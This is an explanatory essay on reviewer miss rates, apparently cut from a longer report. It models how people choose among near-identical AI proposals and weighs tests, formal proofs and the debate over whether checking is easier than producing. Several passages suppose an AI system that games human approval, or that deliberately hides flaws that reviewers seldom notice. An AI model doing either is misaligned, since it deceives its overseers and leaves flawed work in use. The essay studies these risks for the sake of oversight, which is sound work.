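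AI systems also do worse on subtle errors. The three strongest systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. One of these systems caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing small programs to redo the calculations, a method that doesn't depend on noticing anything odd while reading. Natural errors may also be harder to catch. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of 29 real errors in the equations and proofs of 26 papers.

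Combining several AI reviewers can help. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone, though a combined list would also include every system's false alarms. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, like the missing check in the vacation function. Litvak had made them by deleting information instead of changing it.

However, AI reviewers repeat one another's points more than human reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human reviewers. Three AI reviewers are therefore probably less independent than three human reviewers, though the humans may have seen the same problems and chosen to mention different ones.

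AI models can also accept a statement because it is on the right topic, much as people accept that Moses took the animals on the ark. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal citation doesn't support the claim it follows. They almost always noticed a citation to the wrong case. But when the citation gave the right case and the wrong passage, the models caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest examples from court opinions. No model had both a high catch rate on these examples and few false alarms. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer ones may do better.

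### Flaws that depend on outside rules

Some flaws are invisible to anyone who doesn't know a rule from outside the code. Zietsman (2026) planted several of these, including one in a function that calculates how much spare fuel an aircraft must carry. In simplified form:

```
def reserve_minutes(engine):
    if engine == "jet":
        return 45
    return 30
```

International rules require 30 minutes of fuel for jets and 45 for aircraft with piston engines, so the function has the two numbers swapped. Nothing in the code reveals this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the function five times and each time described the swapped numbers as the official ones. Gemini caught the mistake all five times, presumably because it had learned the rule in training.

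Another function broke a rule about which medical codes doctors may use for a patient's main diagnosis. Four models reviewed it five times each, and none of the 20 reviews caught the error. In an earlier test, Claude had caught all five textbook bugs every time. A reviewer can recognize bugs of that kind without knowing any outside rules.

These experiments were small and used bugs designed to make the point, and newer models may know more of the rules. But if a company has never published a rule, such as whether employees must keep a vacation day in reserve, models can't learn it from public sources. Giving reviewers the relevant rules may therefore help more with flaws that depend on such rules than adding reviewers who don't know them.

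### What tests settle

A test turns such a rule into something a computer can check. These three tests cover the requests for 3, 12 and −5 vacation days from the first section:

```
def check(approve):
    assert approve(3, 10) == 7
    assert approve(12, 10) == 10
    assert approve(-5, 10) == 10
```

An `assert` line stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false. The function without the check for negative numbers returns 15 on the last line instead of 10, so that assertion fails. The result doesn't depend on how long the program is or how tired the programmer is.

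With only the first two tests, both versions would pass. Zietsman also wrote tests for the planted bugs, and these caught every one, but Zietsman already knew what the bugs were. Programmers usually write tests without knowing which mistake to expect.

Tests can contain mistakes too. The code above defines `check` but never runs it, so unless something else in the file calls it, even the flawed function passes. Farrag found this problem in a published collection of programs for testing AI reviewers. Its checking code had passed all 533 supposedly correct programs and 252 buggy ones. When Farrag made the tests run, 507 of the supposedly correct programs still passed, and none of the buggy ones did. Someone reading the file would have seen sensible tests and might easily have missed that nothing ran them.

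Running two versions on many automatically generated inputs can also expose differences. This works even when the programmer has renamed or reordered everything, making a diff hard to read. The two vacation programs that differ only in `<=` and `<` would give different results for a request for all 10 remaining days.

When two versions produce different outputs, the written requirement is still needed to determine which is right. Farrag compared supposedly correct programs with the fixes that AI reviewers had proposed for them, and examined 82 cases in which the outputs differed. The requirement supported the fix in 57 of these and the original program in only two. In most of the others, the requirement didn't allow the input or didn't make clear which output was right. Like a diff, comparing outputs also can't reveal a flaw that both versions share.

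### What a formal proof settles

A *formal proof* can cover every possible input. The programmer writes a specification in a precise logical language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the code meets the specification. Once the proof passes, nobody has to read the code to confirm this, but someone still has to check that the specification correctly describes what the code should do.

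Suppose the specification for the vacation function reads as follows:

- If the request is no larger than the balance, return the balance minus the request.
- Otherwise, return the balance unchanged.

The function without the check for negative numbers satisfies this specification for every number, so it could be proved to meet it. With a balance of 10 and a request for −5 days, the specification requires a new balance of 15, which the flawed function returns. The sound function returns 10, so it fails. Anyone thinking only of ordinary requests would see nothing wrong with the specification, and even a perfectly reliable proof checker would accept the flawed function, while the sound one could not be proved correct.

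If the programmer adds a third rule, that the new balance must never be higher than the old one, no function can satisfy all three rules for a request of −5, because the first requires 15 and the third forbids anything above 10. Trying to prove any version correct would expose the conflict, and the programmer would have to decide how to handle negative requests. However, the programmer would add this rule only after thinking of something that most reviewers in the vacation study overlooked.

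## What do miss rates imply for choosing among near-identical AI proposals?

If a person misses half of the serious flaws in AI-written work and has to choose between a sound proposal and a flawed one that look equally good, they will pick the flawed one about a quarter of the time. If the flaw is as hard to notice as the unchecked quantity in the vacation study, they will pick it 39% of the time, which is not far from a coin flip. Asking for more proposals may not help and can make things worse. These results come from simple models and depend on their assumptions.

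### Two proposals, one of them flawed

Suppose an AI model offers a manager two versions of a vacation program, and exactly one of them lacks the check for negative numbers. The simplest model of the manager's choice makes three assumptions:

- The manager misses the flaw with probability *m*.
- A manager who notices the flaw picks the other version.
- A manager who notices nothing picks at random, because the versions seem equally good.

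The manager then picks the flawed version with probability *m*/2. The table applies this formula to miss rates from the code-review experiments. Its last column replaces the third assumption with a pessimistic one, that the flawed version looks better, so every manager who misses the flaw picks it.

| Kind of flaw | Miss rate | Flawed version chosen, if they look equally good | Flawed version chosen, if it looks better |
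|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 35% | 18% | 35% |
| Ordinary bug | about 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Unchecked quantity | 79% | 39% | 79% |

More generally, if a manager who misses the flaw picks the flawed version with probability *q*, the overall probability of picking it is *mq*. This is zero if the sound version always looks better. An appealing layout therefore matters a great deal when the manager misses the flaw, even if the layout has nothing to do with soundness. Training on human approval might push *q* above one half, because it rewards whatever looks good to people.

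The manager might also suspect the sound version. Suppose this happens with probability *f*, independently of whether the manager notices the real flaw, and that the manager picks at random when both versions seem flawed or neither does. The chance of picking the flawed version is then (*m* + *f*)/2. The first reader in the opening section's worked example, who missed 40% of flawed files and flagged 20% of sound ones, would pick the flawed version 30% of the time.

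The miss rates in the table come from people who reviewed a single change, not from people choosing between two finished programs. These rates may be too high for someone who also has a diff that marks only the missing check.

### Comparing impressions instead of guessing

In this model, the reader either sees the flaw or learns nothing. Psychologists once described perception similarly, using the high-threshold model, which predicts that hit rates plotted against false-alarm rates form a straight line. Experiments produce a curve instead, which a National Academies report gives as one reason for rejecting the high-threshold model.

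In signal detection theory, by contrast, even a wrong choice reflects a real impression. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who lifts weights of 18 and 20 grams and occasionally judges the lighter one to be heavier. Random variation in the nervous system made the lighter weight feel heavier on that occasion, so the person wasn't guessing. Likewise, a reader who picks the flawed program may believe it is the sounder of the two.

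Suppose the reader rejects whichever version seems more suspicious. The flawed version's impression is higher by d′ on average, and each impression varies with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two impressions therefore has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and the reader chooses correctly whenever it is above zero:

P(correct choice) = Φ(d′/√2).

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. A reader with a d′ of 1.1 picks the sound version 78% of the time, and one with a d′ of 1.7 picks it 88% of the time. A reader needs a d′ of about 0.95 to reach 75%, the rate usually used to define a just-noticeable difference.

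The reader with a d′ of 1.1 is the same one who was right only 70% of the time in the previous model. The reader does better here because this model uses the strength of each impression. Even when neither version seems bad enough to flag, one usually seems slightly worse. So asking people which of two versions worries them more may work better than asking them to judge each one separately.

Researchers can estimate how often people would choose correctly between two versions without showing anyone both. If people rate how suspicious single files look, each possible cut-off on the rating scale gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the area under the curve of hit rates plotted against false-alarm rates equals the share of correct answers in a two-way choice. This holds even if people's impressions don't follow a bell curve.

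Signal detection theory can also cover cases where the flawed version looks better. If its polish lowers the reader's suspicion by *s* units, the chance of a correct choice becomes Φ((d′ − *s*)/√2). With a d′ of 1.1, that chance falls from 78% when *s* is 0 to 66% when *s* is 0.5 and 50% when *s* is 1.1.

Which model fits better probably depends on why people miss the flaw. Comparing impressions of two versions helps only if the reader has looked at the relevant lines in both. A reader who skipped those lines has no impression of them to compare, so random guessing seems to better describe search errors in long documents.

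### More proposals

Now suppose that each proposal has a probability *b* of being flawed, independently of the others, and that the reader never rejects a sound one. If *b* is 20%, then 100 proposals contain about 80 sound ones and 20 flawed ones. A reader who misses half of the flaws passes all 80 sound proposals and 10 of the flawed ones, so 10 of the 90 that pass are flawed, or 11%. This is the *residual flaw rate*, the chance that a proposal is flawed after the reader has passed it. In general it is

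*bm* / (1 − *b* + *bm*).

| Proposals flawed before checking | Residual rate, *m* = 35% | *m* = 50% | *m* = 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 44.1% |

The number of proposals doesn't appear in the formula. More proposals make it likelier that at least one passes, but they don't make a passing proposal any more trustworthy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a sound proposal when someone picks at random among those that pass:

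(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

Here *a* is the chance that a proposal is sound and passes, *s* (unrelated to the polish above) is the chance that it passes, sound or not, and *N* is the number of proposals. In the example, *a* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.9.

| Proposals | Ends with a sound one | Ends with a flawed one | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 11.1% | 0.1% |

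The chance of success levels off at *a*/*s*, or 89%. On real tasks, the gap between having a good answer available and selecting it can be much larger. Iyengar reports that when an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered mathematics problems many times, at least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

The residual rate stays at 11% only if every task is equally hard for the AI model. Suppose 5% of proposals are flawed on half of the tasks and 80% on the other half, and the reader misses half of the flaws. With one proposal per task, 27% of the proposals that pass are flawed. If the reader requests new proposals for each task until one passes, 35% of those that pass are flawed, because the extra requests go mostly to the hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same residual-rate formula for AI training data.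 It notes that the number of samples doesn't affect the formula, but selecting samples can still shift the mix in practice.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect with software tests in place of a human reader. They had AI models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked whether it was correct with a larger set of hidden tests. Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the first tests and fail the second. Problems that took many attempts also tended to be harder, so a program that passed after many attempts was more likely to be wrong.

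The researchers then gave each correct program one point and deducted up to eight for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though extra attempts weren't penalized. For a weak model and a heavy penalty, it could be zero. The residual flaw rate explains this. When it is 11%, there are about eight sound proposals for every flawed one, so accepting whatever passes is worthwhile only if a flaw does less than about eight times as much harm as a sound proposal does good.

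But people usually pick the proposal they like best among those that pass, rather than one at random. If sound proposals tend to look better, offering more proposals helps. But suppose every flawed proposal that gets past the reader looks better than every sound one. The reader then picks a flawed proposal whenever at least one gets through. With 20% of proposals flawed and half of the flaws missed, this happens 10% of the time with one proposal, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Iyengar shows that, as the number of proposals grows, the outcome depends on how many of the very highest-rated ones are sound, which has to be measured for each kind of task.

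### Flaws that proposals share

Proposals from the same AI model often aren't independent, because the model may make the same mistake in all of them. If it does, choosing among them can't remove the mistake.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that all five proposals have the same flaw and an 80% chance that none do. If the flaw is present, a reader who judges each proposal separately and misses the flaw half the time will let at least one flawed copy through 97% of the time. The chosen proposal will then be flawed nearly 20% of the time, about as often as with no checking. A reader who finds the flaw in one copy and then looks for it in the others does much better. But if the copies are almost identical, whatever hid the flaw in the first will probably hide it in the rest, so reading all five protects little more than reading one.

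A second AI model helps only if it succeeds on tasks that the first keeps failing. Iyengar found that two older models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, mostly struggled with the same mathematics problems. The correlation between their success rates was 0.80.

AI judges can miss the same errors too. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote can then make matters worse, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

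*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of using AI agents for economic theory, warns of the same problem when one AI model writes a proof and another tries to break it. If both models accept the same false step, the error goes undetected. Passing this check is evidence that a proof is sound, but the second model may have missed a flaw.

### How much information a choice carries

Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*. One bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers, such as which of two proposals is sound. If someone picks the flawed one with probability *p*, the uncertainty that remains after we learn their pick is the *binary entropy*:

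H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) is 0 when *p* is 0 and 1 when *p* is one half. In the first model *p* is *m*/2, so the pick carries 1 − *H*(*m*/2) bits about which proposal is sound, or 0.19 bits at a miss rate of 50%. Identifying the sound proposal would take at least five independent picks at that miss rate, and at least 30 at a miss rate of 79%.

Much of this loss occurs because the pick doesn't show whether the reader found a flaw or guessed. If readers also say which they did, and never report an imaginary flaw, their answer carries 1 − *m* bits. The last column of the table gives the chance of picking at least one flawed proposal in ten such choices.

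| Miss rate | Bits in the pick alone | Bits if the reader also reports guessing | At least one flawed pick in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 79% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 99% |

If people can answer "I can't tell", their answers show which pairs they couldn't decide between, which a forced choice would hide. Someone can then test those pairs or give them to another reader.

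The last column assumes that every choice includes one flawed proposal and that the choices are independent. If only one choice in five includes a flawed proposal, the risk over ten choices at a 50% miss rate is 40% rather than 94%. If every choice includes one, readers would have to miss no more than about 1% of the flaws to keep the risk over ten choices below 5%.

Mistakes can also build on one another. *NOVA* (2026) models AI systems that keep accepted results and use them to look for new ones. If the systems accept a fixed share of invalid results while new valid ones become rarer, the invalid results can accumulate faster. By the residual-rate formula, when 90% of candidates are invalid and half of these pass, about 82% of the accepted results are invalid.

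### Who decides what the reader doesn't notice?

People choosing among AI proposals control only the features they notice, and the rest depend on the system that generated the proposals. If nobody ever notices a flaw, *m* is 1 and the residual flaw rate equals *b*, so the flaw is as common among the chosen proposals as among those on offer.

Choosing a proposal for a visible feature can also mean choosing a hidden flaw. Suppose the vacation program with clear comments lacks the check for negative numbers, while the one with sparse comments has it. A manager who prefers clear comments and misses the flaw will choose the program that lets employees give themselves vacation days. If the AI model often pairs clear comments with this flaw, the manager will keep choosing flawed programs. This could happen even if the model doesn't intend it, since a habit left over from training would have the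 same effect.

Someone who picks one of eight proposals provides at most three bits of information, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any of the eight. If a program has 20 independent details that could each equally well go either way, specifying them all takes 20 bits, so at least 17 must come from something other than the pick, such as the AI system.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a related limit for physical systems. Each bit that a controller learns about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without looking. The result is about physics, but a manager choosing among proposals can also control some outcomes without looking. If the manager decides beforehand that no request may increase an employee's balance, and something enforces that rule, then no proposal can increase a balance,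 even if the manager fails to notice that a check is missing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* offers a way to compare the system's contribution with the person's, by measuring in bits how unlikely a random process would be to produce a result at least as good. If one random draft in a billion would match the proposals, the system has contributed about 30 bits, and a person picking among eight adds at most three. These figures don't measure importance, though, since the decision to reject all eight takes very little information but may matter more than anything else.

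John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes the same pattern in shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks most household goods, from keyboards to refrigerators, have avoidable faults that buyers don't notice. Since these faults don't affect sales, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects people who hand work to AI to have the same trouble, because they won't know what to pay attention to.

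A commenter on the essay, by contrast, mostly discovered unexpected strengths when learning more about popular products. Neither the essay nor the comment offers systematic evidence, but the comment shows that leaving unnoticed details to the producer isn't always bad. A competent AI model may correctly handle negative requests that the manager hasn't thought of. How well it does this depends on the model, and the manager's choice does little to ensure it.

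### Are most differences harmless?

Most small differences between two proposals don't affect whether either is sound. If only 1% of proposals contain a serious flaw and readers miss half of those, about 0.5% of accepted proposals will contain one. That rate hardly matters for meeting summaries, but a company that accepts 1,000 payroll changes a year would introduce about five serious flaws, which may be too many.

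This reply is strongest when someone has measured how common flaws are. People can't judge this reliably from their own reviews, because someone who misses half the flaws and counts only those they find will think flaws are half as common as they are. The reply is also weaker if the flaws are deliberate. A system trying to get a flaw past the reader could put one in every proposal and choose a kind the reader seldom notices.

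### Can tests decide?

A good test can lower the miss rate far more than another reading. Suppose 20% of proposals are flawed and a reader misses half of the flaws. The residual flaw rate, meaning the share of accepted proposals that are flawed, is then 11%. If tests catch 90% of the flaws the reader misses, the combined miss rate is 5% and the residual flaw rate drops to 1.2%. If the tests catch only flaws the reader would have noticed anyway, the residual flaw rate stays at 11%.

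Ordinary tests can't remove the problem completely. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that they are less comprehensive than proof checkers and sometimes accept wrong programs or reject right ones. Stroebl and colleagues found that much of the trouble in their experiment came from a subset of problems with poor tests. Asking for more proposals would be safe with a perfect check, because no flawed proposal would pass, but nobody has such a check for most reports and contracts.

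Tests are still the strongest of these replies for code, so the choice model applies mainly to whatever they don't cover.

### Can people ask for better options?

People could choose among specifications instead of finished programs. "Employees may request a negative number of days" is much easier to reject than a missing condition in a 400-line file. Running both programs on the same inputs before the manager chooses could also reveal that one lets an employee with 10 days left end up with 15.

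But a specification can also leave something out, and if an AI model drafts several specifications, they may all omit the same rule. A complete specification can also be hard to write. In the discussion under the 2024 essay, Wentworth argues that stating precisely what a program should do, in the language of a formal verification tool, often takes at least as much work as writing the program. Sometimes people don't know exactly what they want. Wentworth gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's long-term values, which nobody can specify well enough for a computer to check.

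People could also demand options that differ visibly. This gives them a say over the visible differences, such as whether a vacation program requires a manager to approve each request. It may also reduce shared flaws, if programs with different designs go wrong in different ways. But it doesn't make the remaining flaws easier to see, and a diff between such different programs is nearly useless for finding them.

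The two methods work best together. People can choose among visibly different designs, then use tests and stated rules to check the one they prefer. They would no longer have to compare near-identical programs to find a small flaw, but someone would still have to think of the right rules.

### Is checking easier than producing?

These replies reflect a broader dispute about whether checking work is easier than producing it. If it is, people might safely hand difficult tasks to AI systems and review the results. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives examples where checking is easier. A sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly confirm a solution. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while seeing whether it works takes far less time. However, a quick visit to a website only shows that its visible features work and wouldn't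 reveal a security flaw.

Wentworth argues that examples like sudoku make the principle that checking is easier than solving look more general than it is. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in the class *NP* are hard to solve, but that class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one that prints "hello" and ends, but no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

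Critics answer that a checker doesn't have to handle every possible program. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely tall enough can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, a manager can send back any program that is too hard to follow, or ask for a proof that it stops.

This works when the reader can tell that something is hard to check. One commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguishes between outputs that leave a reviewer unsure and flawed outputs that the reviewer confidently accepts. In the first case the reviewer can ask for an explanation, and the commenter suspects that the second case is rare with a good reviewer. The experiments with code are evidence against this, since even experienced professionals missed about two in five bugs in short programs. Readers who overlook a flaw often don't find the work hard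 to check, so they see no reason to send it back.

The critics have a better argument, which is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike accepts that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a program, but he says it is much easier to judge whether a possible bug is real once another AI model has pointed it out. If, for example, the model reports 80% of the flaws a reader would miss, and the reader believes 90% of those reports, a miss rate of 50% falls to 14%. The chance of picking the flawed one of two similar proposals then falls from 25% to 7%.

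These numbers are invented, on the assumption that the second model doesn't share the first one's blind spots. They also leave out false reports, which misled some of OpenAI's trainers. A reader who has dealt with every reported flaw still doesn't know whether others remain, because confirming that a program handles every input correctly is much harder than confirming that it mishandles −5.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that checking takes less effort than producing with the claim that checking is reliable. A program that would have taken a week to write might take an hour to read, and the reader might still miss half of its bugs. The experiments on miss rates test only reliability, and they show that unaided checking is often unreliable. Reliability is what matters to someone choosing between two finished proposals, who has already saved the effort of writing them.

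Deciding whether to use AI at all involves a different comparison, between the flaws left in AI proposals and those left in people's own work. If a programmer's own code would contain a serious flaw 15% of the time after review, AI proposals that have one 11% of the time after review are an improvement. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose views Wentworth's essay disputes, expects people to delegate much of the work of making AI safe to AI systems. For that, checking only has to be good enough to make delegation better than the alternative.

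The two sides disagree most about systems that might try to deceive the reader. Wentworth worries that such a system can search for whatever the reader fails to notice, so its flaws would be missed much more often than the ordinary bugs used to measure miss rates. Critics respond that even deliberately hidden flaws in code tend to be easy to recognize once someone points them out, and they cite contests for writing innocent-looking malicious programs as evidence. If the critics are right, much depends on whether the system that looks for flaws can find them and will report them.
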